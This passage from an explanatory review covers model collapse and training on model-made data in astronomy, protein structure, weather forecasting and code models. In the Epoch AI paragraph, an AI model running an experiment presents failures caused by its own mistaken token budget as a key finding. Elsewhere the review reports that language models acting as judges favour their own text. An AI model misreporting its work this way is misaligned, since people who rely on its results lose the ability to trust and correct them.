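grows without limit. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the error disappears if the sum grows without limit, and otherwise levels off above zero. Any constant real share is enough, even one in a million. The share can even fall towards zero if it does so as slowly as 1/ln *n*, but not if it falls like 1/√*n*.

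These results describe what happens after infinitely many generations, and the error can shrink very slowly along the way. If more than half of the new data are real, halving the squared error takes about twice as much data, as it would with real data alone. With a real share of 10%, it takes 32 times as much, and with 1% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. In one simulation with a real share of 10%, the pool grew to a million values, about 100,000 of them real, but the estimate was only about as accurate as an average of 100 real values. Someone who knew which values were real could have averaged all 100,000 of them. Astronomers running a survey normally know which images came from their telescope, but people who collect text from the web often don't know which of it was written by a model.

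An experiment with an image generator mostly matched the theory. As long as any of the new training pictures were real, the generated pictures stayed better than the first model's. But when most of the new training pictures were synthetic, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict.

New data also limit a systematic shift. In the brightness example, if the real share *r* stays constant, the total shift settles at *b*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or nine times *b* when 10% of the data are real. Taori and Hashimoto's analysis gives the same limit for bias in the labels. Both limits hold only if the real data are a random sample, not the old detector's selection.

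### A flaw that stays the same

By contrast, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows that if even 1% of the training data is synthetic, enlarging the training set can stop improving the model.

Suppose an old program measures every asteroid as 0.2 magnitudes too bright and supplies 10% of a survey's measurements. The overall average is then 0.02 magnitudes too bright, however many measurements the survey collects. In general, the squared error can't fall below the square of the synthetic share (here 10%) times the square of the program's error. Dohmatob and colleagues prove an equivalent result for linear regression with very large datasets. Giving synthetic examples less weight lowers this minimum but removes it only if the weight goes to zero.

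Whether the floor matters depends on how much data there is. If a single measurement has a typical random error of 0.2 magnitudes, and 1% of the measurements come from the old program, the floor is 0.002 magnitudes. The random error of the combined measurements is larger than that until the survey has about 10,000 of them. After that, adding more data in the same proportions soon stops helping. This may be why Kazdan and colleagues found that a little synthetic data can help when real data are scarce, but any amount does harm when they are plentiful.

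The theory also predicts that larger models usually degrade more when the synthetic data differ substantially from the real data. This tendency can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

The floor at 1% synthetic data is compatible with the finding that 1% real data is eventually enough, because the two results rest on different assumptions about the generator. Turgeman and Tirer refit it in every round, so its mistakes shrink as real data accumulate. Dohmatob and colleagues keep its flaw constant while the dataset grows. A survey that keeps adding labels from one old detector resembles Dohmatob and colleagues' setup. Retraining the detector brings the survey closer to Turgeman and Tirer's, but only if the new real data include the cases that the old detector got wrong.

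*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another, and finds that a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable. A simulator whose settings never change should count as a stable source. Detectors trained on its output would share its gaps, but those gaps wouldn't widen from one generation to the next.

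### Rejecting bad examples

In the cases described so far, every generated example went into the training data. A person, a program or another model can check the examples first and reject some of them. The next model then learns from better examples than its predecessor typically produced, so checking can improve a model as well as prevent collapse.

Suppose a generator draws artificial asteroid images, and 60% of them are realistic. A checker accepts 90% of the realistic images and 20% of the others. Of every 100 images, it accepts 54 realistic ones and 8 others, so 87% of the accepted images are realistic. If the next generator reproduces that mixture exactly and the same checker filters its output, the share rises to 97%. A checker can raise this share without being able to draw images itself, as long as it accepts realistic images at a higher rate than unrealistic ones.

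Now let 5% of the realistic images show fast asteroids. An even-handed checker accepts 90% of these too. Another checker, trained on a catalogue with few fast asteroids, accepts only 10% of them:

| Round of checking | Realistic images, with either checker | Fast asteroids, even-handed checker | Fast asteroids, catalogue-trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 87% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
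| 2 | 97% | 4.8% | 0.06% |
| 3 | 99% | 5.0% | 0.007% |

Both checkers make the images more realistic at almost exactly the same rate, so someone who tracked only realism couldn't tell the checkers apart. If the original generator drew no fast asteroids, neither checker could bring them back, because a checker can only choose among the images it receives.

Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, study checkers that have only part of the real data, such as a hospital that compares synthetic records with those of its own patients. As an example of successful checking, they cite Yunzhen Feng and colleagues, who kept the model-written texts that best matched a correct reference text. This method needs a trustworthy reference, and a hospital's own patients are a poor reference for patients elsewhere.

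Qiao and colleagues prove that accumulation doesn't protect against such a checker. In their version of the bell curve, the checker keeps the generated values closest to a fixed target. The centre of the curve moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, quickly at first and then slowly, even though all the old data stay in the pool. The variance shrinks because each accepted batch is narrower than the curve that produced it, and the original data become an ever smaller share of the pool.

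They also ran ten rounds with an image generator, producing four pictures for every one they kept. Ten organisations each held a reference set with an uneven mixture of subjects. The table shows results for small photographs of animals and vehicles. FID measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones as a group (lower is better), and recall measures variety, as before:

| How they chose the pictures | FID | Recall |
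|---|---|---|
| At random | 106 | 0.48 |
| Closest to the average of the reference set | 116 | 0.35 |
| Best match to the variation in the reference set | 115 | 0.47 |
| Most typical of each group of generated pictures | 102 | 0.40 |
| Best match to the ten reference sets together | 71 | 0.58 |

The two methods that relied on one uneven reference set did worse than choosing at random. In another test, the reference set contained only aeroplanes, and the pictures quickly became less varied. The method in the last row, which combines the organisations' references without sharing their original pictures, clearly did best. The combined reference still lacks anything that none of the ten organisations has.

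The experiment is harsher than ordinary accumulation because the team kept the original photographs out of the pool. The damage also depends on what the pictures show. For faces, all the checking methods beat random choice on FID, probably because even an uneven set of faces shows what most faces have in common.

A checker for asteroids should therefore test something other than resemblance to known asteroids. The Minor Planet Center's orbit check comes close to doing this, because an unusual-looking object can pass it. However, it can't recover objects the detector never reported.

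### The dispute over what collapse means

Researchers disagree about how dangerous these loops are. Xie and Hu write that collapse is inevitable without real data, that small amounts of synthetic data can cause it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) consider such warnings greatly overstated.

Part of the disagreement is about words. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, which fall into three groups:

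- The average error on real data rises, whether slightly, catastrophically or without limit.
- The output changes shape. Variety shrinks to nothing, separate groups vanish or merge, rare cases disappear, or the model invents cases that don't exist.
- Extra training data help less than they would if all the data were real.

Two teams can therefore disagree about whether the same result shows collapse. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the FID of generated faces doubled by the fifth generation of accumulation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because quality had declined. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the result as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, because the decline had stopped.

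When each generation's data replaces the last, the bell curve's variance shrinks and its distance from the original curve grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the centre wanders. The shrinking variance adds only a limited amount to the distance.

They mainly argue that the most alarming results come from conditions that nobody expects in practice. Real data stays available as synthetic data accumulates, datasets grow, and filtering improves. Under these more realistic conditions, they don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. The evidence on accumulation supports them, as long as the errors are mostly random and the checkers aren't badly one-sided.

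They also argue that total collapse could take a long time. If a model is just a table of frequencies, the expected number of generations before one kind replaces all the others is proportional to the size of the dataset. With the amount of text now available, people could train trillions of models before noticing a collapse. But a large dataset doesn't protect a kind that has only a few examples in it.

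Schaeffer and colleagues accept this point. They expect some rare cases to disappear, say that nobody knows how many or how fast, and call the loss of diversity a real problem. More worried researchers tend to measure such things. The floor that Dohmatob and colleagues describe belongs to the third group of definitions, since extra data can become useless without the error rising. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the total share of bags looked healthy while typical bags became scarce.

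Both sides can be right about the same loop. Suppose a survey begins with 10,000 asteroids, and a simple frequency-counting generator adds 10,000 artificial ones in each of ten rounds. In the last column, 1,000 of each round's additions are newly observed asteroids instead. The table gives the chance that the data still contain each kind at the end:

| Kind of asteroid | Replacement | Accumulation | Accumulation with new observations |
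|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100, recorded 100 times | nearly 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000, recorded once | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000, missed by chance | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| Any frequency, never visible to the detector | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accumulation keeps everything the survey ever recorded, so the average error can stay stable for as long as the loop runs. It adds nothing to the last two rows, but the missing kinds of asteroid barely affect the average if they are rare.

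New observations can fill the third row because those asteroids were missing only by chance. *When Does Generating More Help?* (2026) reports a similar benefit from new material when language models learn to solve mathematics and physics problems. With the number of training examples fixed, training on new real questions worked at least as well as training on extra answers to the old ones, and usually better.

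The last row stays at zero because the same detector determines which new observations count as asteroids. However many new images the survey collected, it would record no asteroids of the kind the detector misses.

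## Model-made training data in other sciences

It is hard to measure which blind spots a new asteroid detector inherited from an earlier one, because the asteroids the earlier one missed never enter the survey's record. Some other sciences have a second record made without the earlier model, such as laboratory measurements of a protein or estimates of a hurricane's winds from aircraft and satellites. Researchers can compare the two records to find the inherited error, and sometimes use the second to correct it.

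### Proteins that are too regular

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow, so biologists often use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts it from the amino acid sequence. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 partly on the model's own confident predictions, a form of self-training. The training data still included structures measured in laboratories, and adding the predictions made the final model more accurate.

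AlphaFold 3, a generative model, tended to predict false compact structure in disordered regions, the stretches of a protein that have no fixed shape. Its developers reduced the problem by training it partly on predictions from an earlier AlphaFold version, which represents these regions as long, loose loops.

The same kind of prediction can be poor training data for another task. In *AlphaFold Database Debiasing for Robust Inverse Folding*, Tan, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models that work in the opposite direction, taking a shape and predicting a sequence that would fold into it. They collected roughly 20,000 proteins that had both a laboratory structure and a confident AlphaFold prediction. The two structures differed by only about 0.2 ångströms on average, roughly an eighth of the distance between two bonded carbon atoms.

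They trained five existing models on each version and tested them all on other laboratory structures. The table gives the share of amino acids that each model got right:

| Model | Trained on laboratory structures | Trained on predictions | Trained on corrected predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| StructGNN | 32.6% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| GraphTrans | 32.8% | 27.1% | 30.6% |
| GVP | 34.8% | 24.4% | 31.2% |
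| ProteinMPNN | 42.3% | 26.5% | 35.2% |
| PiFold | 43.7% | 17.7% | 35.4% |

PiFold was the best model when trained on laboratory structures and the worst when trained on AlphaFold's predictions. Tan and colleagues found that bond lengths and angles vary less in AlphaFold's structures than in real ones, and they suspect that stronger models learn more of these artificial regularities. Training error fell in much the same way on both kinds of data, so it did not reveal the problem.

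To correct AlphaFold's predictions, the team trained a small network to repair laboratory structures that they had damaged by moving some of the atoms. They then ran the predictions through it, which closed between 55% and 68% of the gap, depending on the model. However, the network was trained on laboratory structures of the same proteins whose predictions it corrected, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works on the millions of proteins that have only a prediction, where it would be most useful. It also doesn't test a mixture of real and predicted structures, which is what AlphaFold 2 was trained on.

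### A weather record that is partly a forecast

Weather stations and satellites leave gaps, which meteorologists fill with a reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physical forecasting model. The model forecasts the weather a few hours ahead, software adjusts the forecast towards the new observations, and the next forecast starts from the adjusted one. The best-known reanalysis, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and has grid points about 28 kilometres apart.

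New observations enter at every step, so the physical model's errors can't build up freely the way a generator's errors do under replacement. But observations can't correct details too fine for the grid to represent. For example, a tropical cyclone's strongest winds blow in a narrow ring around its eye. Luong and Kieu (2025) point out in *Retrieving Tropical Cyclone Intensity from Climate Reanalysis using Deep Learning* that the true peak may not fall on a grid point, so gridded data always understate it.

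AI models that learned from ERA5 have nevertheless become very good at predicting where storms will go. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared two of them with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 41 cyclones in 2025. Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the storm's position better than the physics-based forecasts for about 90% of the cyclones, and its GenCast did so for 78%. But in an earlier study that Chalumeau and colleagues cite, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that physics-based forecasts were better for record-breaking weather.

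Wind strength is much harder for these models. *AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) compared ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, with IBTrACS, an international archive of observed storms. Across 70 storms in 2025, AIFS was wrong by 28.9 knots on average, and its average bias was −28.8 knots, or about 53 kilometres an hour too weak. The two figures are almost equal because nearly all the errors were underestimates.

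Part of that gap comes from differing definitions of intensity. *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) explains that ERA5 stores instantaneous winds on a grid, which don't directly match the intensities that storm agencies report. A model that copied ERA5 perfectly would therefore still disagree with the archive. Whatever the cause of the gap, the forecast is too weak for someone deciding whether to evacuate.

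### How much of the weakness comes from the data

The training method contributes to the bias, as does ERA5. Suppose a storm is equally likely to be in one of two places, with winds of 100 knots where it is and 20 knots where it isn't. If a model is trained to minimize squared error and must give a single forecast, it does best by predicting 60 knots in both places. The forecast then contains no strong storm, even though the model has learned nothing false about how strong storms get.

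Philippé, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts*, separated these causes by training three versions of nearly the same model. The first was trained only on ERA5, and its storms were clearly too weak within 12 hours of the start of a forecast. The other two were trained further on ECMWF's operational analyses, the starting points for its daily forecasts. For one, this further training used single six-hour steps. For the other, it used "rollout", in which a model makes several steps in a row, here up to 72 hours, and is penalised for errors in all of them. A storm's position is less certain further ahead, so rollout gives the model a stronger incentive to blur the storm.

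The rollout version predicted tracks well but made storms far too weak. The version without rollout kept most of the improvement in tracks, and beyond 36 hours it predicted the pressure at a storm's centre better than ECMWF's physical model did. Lower pressure means a stronger storm. In a four-day forecast for Cyclone Mocha in 2023, the version without rollout predicted 946 hectopascals and the rollout version predicted 971. The observed value was 944.

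Both versions were trained on the same data, so the difference between them can't come from ERA5. But the comparison used pressure, which reanalyses represent somewhat better than wind, so ERA5 could still be a cause of the weak winds.

Chalumeau and colleagues examined storm winds in FGN and GenCast, which produce many separate forecasts instead of one average. This should reduce the blurring. Both models were trained first on ERA5 and then on operational analyses. Their peak winds were still weaker than those in the operational analyses, and the spread of storm strengths remained close to ERA5's. A coarse grid doesn't fully explain this, because the team compared everything on the same grid. It looks like an inherited bias that later training only partly removed, but the team notes that a resemblance to ERA5 doesn't prove that ERA5 caused it. Training the same model with and without ERA5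 would be a better test.

The models made the whole range of storms too weak, but they had learned that lower pressure goes with stronger wind. When Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the forecasts by wind and by pressure, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analyses.

The choice of reference also affects which model looks best. For an earlier set of storms, from 2021 to 2023, the team compared forecast wind strength with ERA5, and the physics-based forecasts came out too strong. But ERA5's own winds are too weak, so this result can't show whether those forecasts were wrong. The perfect asteroid detector had the same problem when its extra finds were scored against the old catalogue and counted as false alarms.

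### Ten megabytes of observed storms

The storm archive makes it possible to correct the forecasts directly. Allen and colleagues left AIFS unchanged and trained a second program to predict its errors, using storms from 2016 to 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed and built the program in a few hours under one scientist's direction. The table shows results for 2025 in the North Atlantic and East Pacific, where official human forecasts are also available. FNV3 is a Google model trained specially for cyclones. Rapid intensification means a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in a day.

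| Wind speed, in knots | AIFS | AIFS with correction | FNV3 | Official forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, all cases | 35.3 | 11.0 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Average bias, all cases | −35.3 | −3.2 | −4.5 | +0.6 |
| Average error, rapid intensification | 71.1 | 20.9 | 23.8 | 20.1 |
| Average bias, rapid intensification | −71.1 | −19.5 | −23.0 | −19.7 |

The correction removed about 90% of the overall bias. It left a bias of 19.5 knots during rapid intensification, but human forecasters had almost the same bias, so the remaining error probably reflects how hard it is to predict when a storm will strengthen. The correction program also receives current information about the storm, which AIFS doesn't use. Some of its advantage may come from having the storm's current strength as an input, and the rest from training on observed storms.

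Luong and Kieu ran a cleaner test of how much information about a storm's strength a coarse record retains. They trained a network to predict each storm's observed strength from only the gridded weather around it, using a NASA reanalysis even coarser than ERA5. Its estimates of maximum wind were typically off by 8 to 10 metres per second (16 to 19 knots). These errors are smaller than those of existing methods using the same data but still large, and the researchers suspect that the grid holds too little information to do much better.

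Google DeepMind trained one model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on both kinds of data: about 20 terabytes of gridded analyses and about 10 megabytes of storm records, a ratio of about two million to one (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*). The model predicts the weather on the usual grid and also predicts where storm centres will be. It predicts each storm's peak wind, pressure and size as separate numbers, so the grid no longer limits how strong a predicted storm can be.

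On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts of wind strength were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of HAFS, a specialised American model with a much finer grid. Its five-day track forecasts were off by 230 kilometres on average, compared with 370 for ECMWF's physics-based system and 335 for GenCast. Learning from storm records also improved the track forecasts, by the equivalent of about six hours of extra warning at long range. During the 2025 season, the model helped the US National Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would intensify rapidly and strike Jamaica, according to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026).

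These results resemble the use of new labels to repair the detection of faint asteroids. The gridded data contained signs of each storm's strength but gave the wrong value for it, and about 5,000 observed storms were enough for a model to learn how those signs relate to the actual strength. If the grid had contained no trace of a storm, the archive could not have helped in the same way.

### Places without weather stations

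Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026), in *WeatherNext 3*, extend the approach to everyday weather. They note that models trained only on an analysis reproduce its biases in their forecasts, and that analyses are weak on surface temperature and rainfall, among other variables. Their model therefore also learns from satellite images, rainfall estimates, ships, buoys and roughly 20,000 weather stations. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026) describes a regional system that learns from station measurements without any reanalysis.

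Observations have their own selection effect. Most of the stations in the densest networks that Rasp and colleagues used are in Europe and North America. At first their model had strong temperature biases in places with few measurements, such as the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans. To correct this, they picked 2,000 random locations for every hour of training data and filled in temperatures from the analyses, as if a station stood at each one. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening forecasts for stations kept out of training.

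The choice was sensible because a physically based estimate is much better than none. But in those places the model is again learning from an earlier model, with few measurements to correct it. Testing against the held-out stations tells us little about the result, because they come from the same networks and have the same gaps. A few temporary stations in the Andes would be a better check than thousands more in Europe.

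### A galaxy model that relies on the catalogue

An earlier model's output can also do harm when a later model uses it as an input. AION-1 is a foundation model for astronomy, a general model that researchers can adapt to many tasks. It learned from more than 200 million objects in five surveys. Its inputs include images and data that survey software computed from them, such as brightness measurements and a segmentation map, which marks the pixels that belong to each object.

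Kendiukhov (2026), in *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, tested whether the map or the image matters more by changing the map but not the image. Moving the map's outlines by 25 pixels lowered AION-1's estimate of a typical galaxy's brightness by 79%, although all of the galaxy's light was still in the image. Its estimates of size, shape and distance changed too. An edit of similar size to an input that shouldn't matter had almost no effect.

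The model uses the map mainly to tell whether there is an object at the centre. Shrinking the central outline by 5 pixels made the brightness estimate collapse, but enlarging the outline by 10 pixels barely changed the estimate. In images of overlapping galaxies, the way the software had divided the light between them made no difference.

Wrong brightness measurements did even more damage. Kendiukhov asked for a galaxy's brightness in green light and supplied different inputs alongside the same image:

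| Input besides the image | Typical error, in magnitudes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.067 |
| Correct brightness in other colours | 0.034 |
| Wrong brightness in other colours | 0.621 |
| Correct segmentation map | 0.069 |
| Wrong segmentation map | 0.168 |

Adding correct catalogue measurements to the image halved the model's error, while adding wrong ones made the error nine times as large as with the image alone. Training encouraged the model to rely on the measurements and rarely penalized it for doing so, because the catalogue and the image usually agree. A larger version of AION-1 was about 1.6 times as sensitive to a wrong map, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

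Kendiukhov examined 5,000 survey images to find out how often the map is wrong. In 184 of them (3.68%), the software had marked no object at the target galaxy's position. These misses were far from random, as the rate rose from 0.33% among the brightest eighth of the galaxies to 7.62% in the second-faintest eighth.

He then estimated how these misses would affect a study of the universe's expansion. Such studies group galaxies by redshift, the stretching of their light, which indicates distance. They need a very accurate average redshift for each group. He assigned maps from real misses to a random 3.68% of the galaxies in a test sample, and did this 40 times. The error in the worst group was typically 71% of the limit set by a major Rubin Observatory collaboration, and it exceeded that limit in 12 of the 40 runs. Using blank maps instead would have exaggerated the problem three- or fourfold,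 because when the software missed a galaxy, it still marked the objects around it and never returned a blank map.

A reanalysis takes in new measurements at every step, but a segmentation map comes from the same pixels that AION-1 already receives. The map therefore adds no independent evidence, and its mistakes can outweigh the original data. An independent measurement can protect an estimate from these mistakes only if it contains information about the quantity being estimated. A spectrum, which splits a galaxy's light into its wavelengths, is a separate measurement. When Kendiukhov added spectra, a wrong map's effect on the redshift estimate fell about a hundredfold. Its effect on the shape estimate hardly changed, which makes sense because a spectrum contains little information about shape.

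When there is no spectrum, leaving out the map solves the problem without retraining. The redshift estimates improved slightly, and the brightness estimates were about as accurate as before. The brightness result is weaker evidence because its reference values came from the survey's own catalogue, while the reference redshifts came from separate spectra.

The 3.68% also doesn't measure the share of all galaxies that the survey misses. All 5,000 galaxies in the sample had spectra, so astronomers already knew where to look for them. The sample could not have included a galaxy that no catalogue had listed.

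## Language models trained on text written by earlier models

Developers train language models on model-written text by accident when they collect web pages that models wrote, and by design when they have models write, rewrite or grade training examples. They can label, check and delete these examples, but they have to guess which web pages a model wrote.

### AI text on the web

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, looked for signs of AI authorship in 490,000 English-language pages. They drew 10,000 from each of 49 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, took between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram gave each page a score from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and the team counted the pages that scored 0.2 or more. In July 2026 that was 10% of them. The table gives half-yearly averages for four kinds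 of web address:

| | .com | .org | .edu | .gov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2022 | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Second half of 2023 | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Second half of 2024 | 4.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Second half of 2025 | 6.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| First half of 2026 | 9.4% | 4.6% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The last .gov figure comes from about 5 pages out of 669, so the ups and downs in that column mean little.

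The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The Pew Research Center treats these as probable false alarms in its methodology for the study. Correcting for the same rate of false alarms in July 2026 would lower the 10% to about 9%. The detector may also have missed some AI pages, which would raise the figure, but the study doesn't measure how many.

As a check, the team ran 62,370 of the pages through a commercial detector from the same company, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Because people wrote most of the pages, two detectors would agree on most of them even if they flagged pages at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Together, the two figures imply that chance alone would produce about 90% agreement, and that when one detector flagged a page, the other flagged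 it only about six times in ten. The totals are therefore more reliable than the verdict on any single page. Detectors from one company may also share blind spots, and comparing their results can't reveal what both missed.

Old pages lower the overall share. In the July 2026 sample, 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release showed signs of AI. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, so this figure is based on at most about 1,500 pages, which may not be typical. The figure also averages over more than three years of publication, so the share is probably higher among the newest pages.

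Neither percentage measures the share of AI text in a training set, because pages differ in length, developers filter what they collect, and Common Crawl includes little text from behind paywalls and logins.

### Training examples that developers order from models

Deliberate use takes several forms, and the earlier model's weaknesses enter each of them differently:

- **Rewritten documents.** A model turns a messy web page into clear prose. The facts come from the original page, but unusual details can get lost in the rewriting.
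- **Worked solutions.** A model solves problems step by step, and the developer keeps the solutions that reach the right answer. Problems that the model can't solve drop out.
- **A stronger model's answers.** A smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, including its mistakes.
- **Judgements.** A model grades examples, and the developer trains on the best-graded ones or uses the grades as rewards. Even if people wrote every example, the grading model determines which ones count.

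Models trained on text written by earlier models can perform very well. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) covers several cases from programming. In 2023 a small model called phi-1, which had learned partly from text by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. A larger model, Magicoder, later reached 70.7%. Its developers had a GPT model write new problems based on fragments of real code, so some of the variety in the problems came from human programmers. Both models learned from another model's text, not repeatedly from their own, so their scores don't show what would happen over many rounds of training.

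Pew's method can't measure deliberate use, because the examples don't have to appear on a public page. In programming, accidental and deliberate use are hard to separate. Programmers publish code that AI tools wrote, and later models may train on it. AI tools now review some of the code too. Song and colleagues cite a count of 60 million reviews by Copilot, the AI tool of the code-sharing site GitHub.

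### Outside checks and model judges

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A software test runs a program and compares its output with the right answer. Neither result depends on whether the text looks familiar to a model. A model used as a judge is less reliable because it can make the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer.

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each and gets 70 right. An identical copy then solves each question itself and approves the answers that match its own. If the copy always picks the same option as the original, it approves all 100 answers, of which 70% are right. A different model that is also right 70% of the time but makes its mistakes independently would approve about 49 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones, so 94% of the approved answers would be right. For two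 models that learned from much the same text, the figure would probably be between 70% and 94%.

Language models used as judges also tend to favour their own writing. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that leading models of the time rated their own text above text by other models or by people. If a developer used such a model to select training examples, it might therefore reject a better human example in favour of its own text.

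Outside checks also miss some errors. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval but tests each program more thoroughly. For the four models that Song and colleagues studied, between about 10% and 18% of the programs that passed the original tests failed the HumanEval+ tests.

Even a perfect check creates a selection effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 1,000 easy problems and 1,000 hard ones, and succeeds in 80% of the easy attempts and 2% of the hard ones. The check passes about 8,000 solutions to easy problems and 200 to hard ones. All are correct, but only 2% of the training examples come from hard problems, even though half the problems were hard. Keeping one solution per problem would raise that share to 15%, but it can't go higher without more attempts, because the model solved only 18% of the hard problems even once.

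The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. This is what one would expect if outside checks produce better training data, but it is weak evidence because open-ended tasks may simply be harder. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A test that only checked whether the experiment's code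 ran would not have caught the mistake.

### Code models that select their own training data

Song and colleagues compared outside checks with self-review in a training loop, using four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In each of five rounds, the current model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the next model trained on those.

Some runs had no filter. Others used a fixed rule that accepted programs if they compiled (roughly, if they were valid Python) or if they were long enough and not too repetitive. In the self-review runs, the model wrote 20,000 programs and kept the quarter it scored highest. The score was either the probability the model gave the code or how strongly it favoured the verdict "good" over "bad".

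The table gives the share of HumanEval+ problems that each model solved. Where there were two versions of a filter, it gives the better one:

| Model | Start | Round 5, no filter | Round 5, fixed rule | Round 5, self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

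Every model scored far lower at the end than at the start. Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs checks from outside the model, but these scores don't show that such checks worked better, because self-review had the best result for three of the four models. On a second set of problems, MBPP+, the same runs ranked differently, and StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter.

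The differences are also small compared with the noise. SantaCoder's score under self-review jumped from 6.1% to 10.4% between the fourth and fifth rounds. In another test, the team reversed some of the compile check's decisions. The final model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score when no decisions were reversed, 4% when 5% were reversed, and 26% when 20% were reversed. More errors can't really have made the check better, so single runs like these are a poor basis for ranking filters.

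The outside check did better on one measure, the share of programs counted as able to run. In Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, this was 90% for programs that passed the compile check, 33% for unfiltered programs and 32% for those the model selected, so on this measure self-review was no better than accepting everything. But these figures include programs that stopped only because a software library was missing. In a separate breakdown, 4% of unfiltered programs and 11% of compile-checked ones ran without any error. A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing, which may be why the compile check helped little with solving problems.

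Song and colleagues prove when self-review becomes useless. Suppose the model writes a program *c* with probability *p*(*c*), and the reviewer accepts it with probability *r*(*c*). Among accepted programs, the share of *c* is

*p*(*c*) × *r*(*c*) / (the sum of *p* × *r* over all programs).

If *r* is the same for every program the model is likely to write, it cancels, and the share is *p*(*c*), as it would be without review. This happens with the identical judge in the multiple-choice example. According to the paper, the "good" or "bad" filter drifted into this state. Its pass rate can't be used to confirm that, because the filter was designed to keep the top 25% in every round.

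Without a filter, SantaCoder's score on HumanEval+ fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in the first round, and only to 7.3% over the next four. Its MBPP+ score fell more gradually, from 29.4% to 17.2% after one round and 1.9% after five. Training the same model on 5,000 human-written programs would show how much of the first drop comes from narrow extra training and how much from training on the model's own code.

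In a further run, the team added 5% fresh, verified programs to the filtered ones in each round. The final model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% without the fresh programs. This is still consistent with the theory that new real data stabilise a loop, because 5% should help only a little in so few rounds, and random variation could easily hide a benefit that small. In the earlier brightness example, with each generation's data replacing the last, making 5% of the data real lowers the squared error after five generations from 5 to 4.1 times that of the first.

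### Skipping the words a model already predicts

A developer who can't tell which web pages are AI-written could still change how the model learns from them. During training, a language model normally receives a penalty of −ln *p* for each token, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct token. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) propose truncated cross-entropy, which sets the penalty to zero whenever *p* is above a threshold such as 0.9. Models give unusually high probabilities to text they generated themselves, so ignoring confident predictions should reduce that text's influence.

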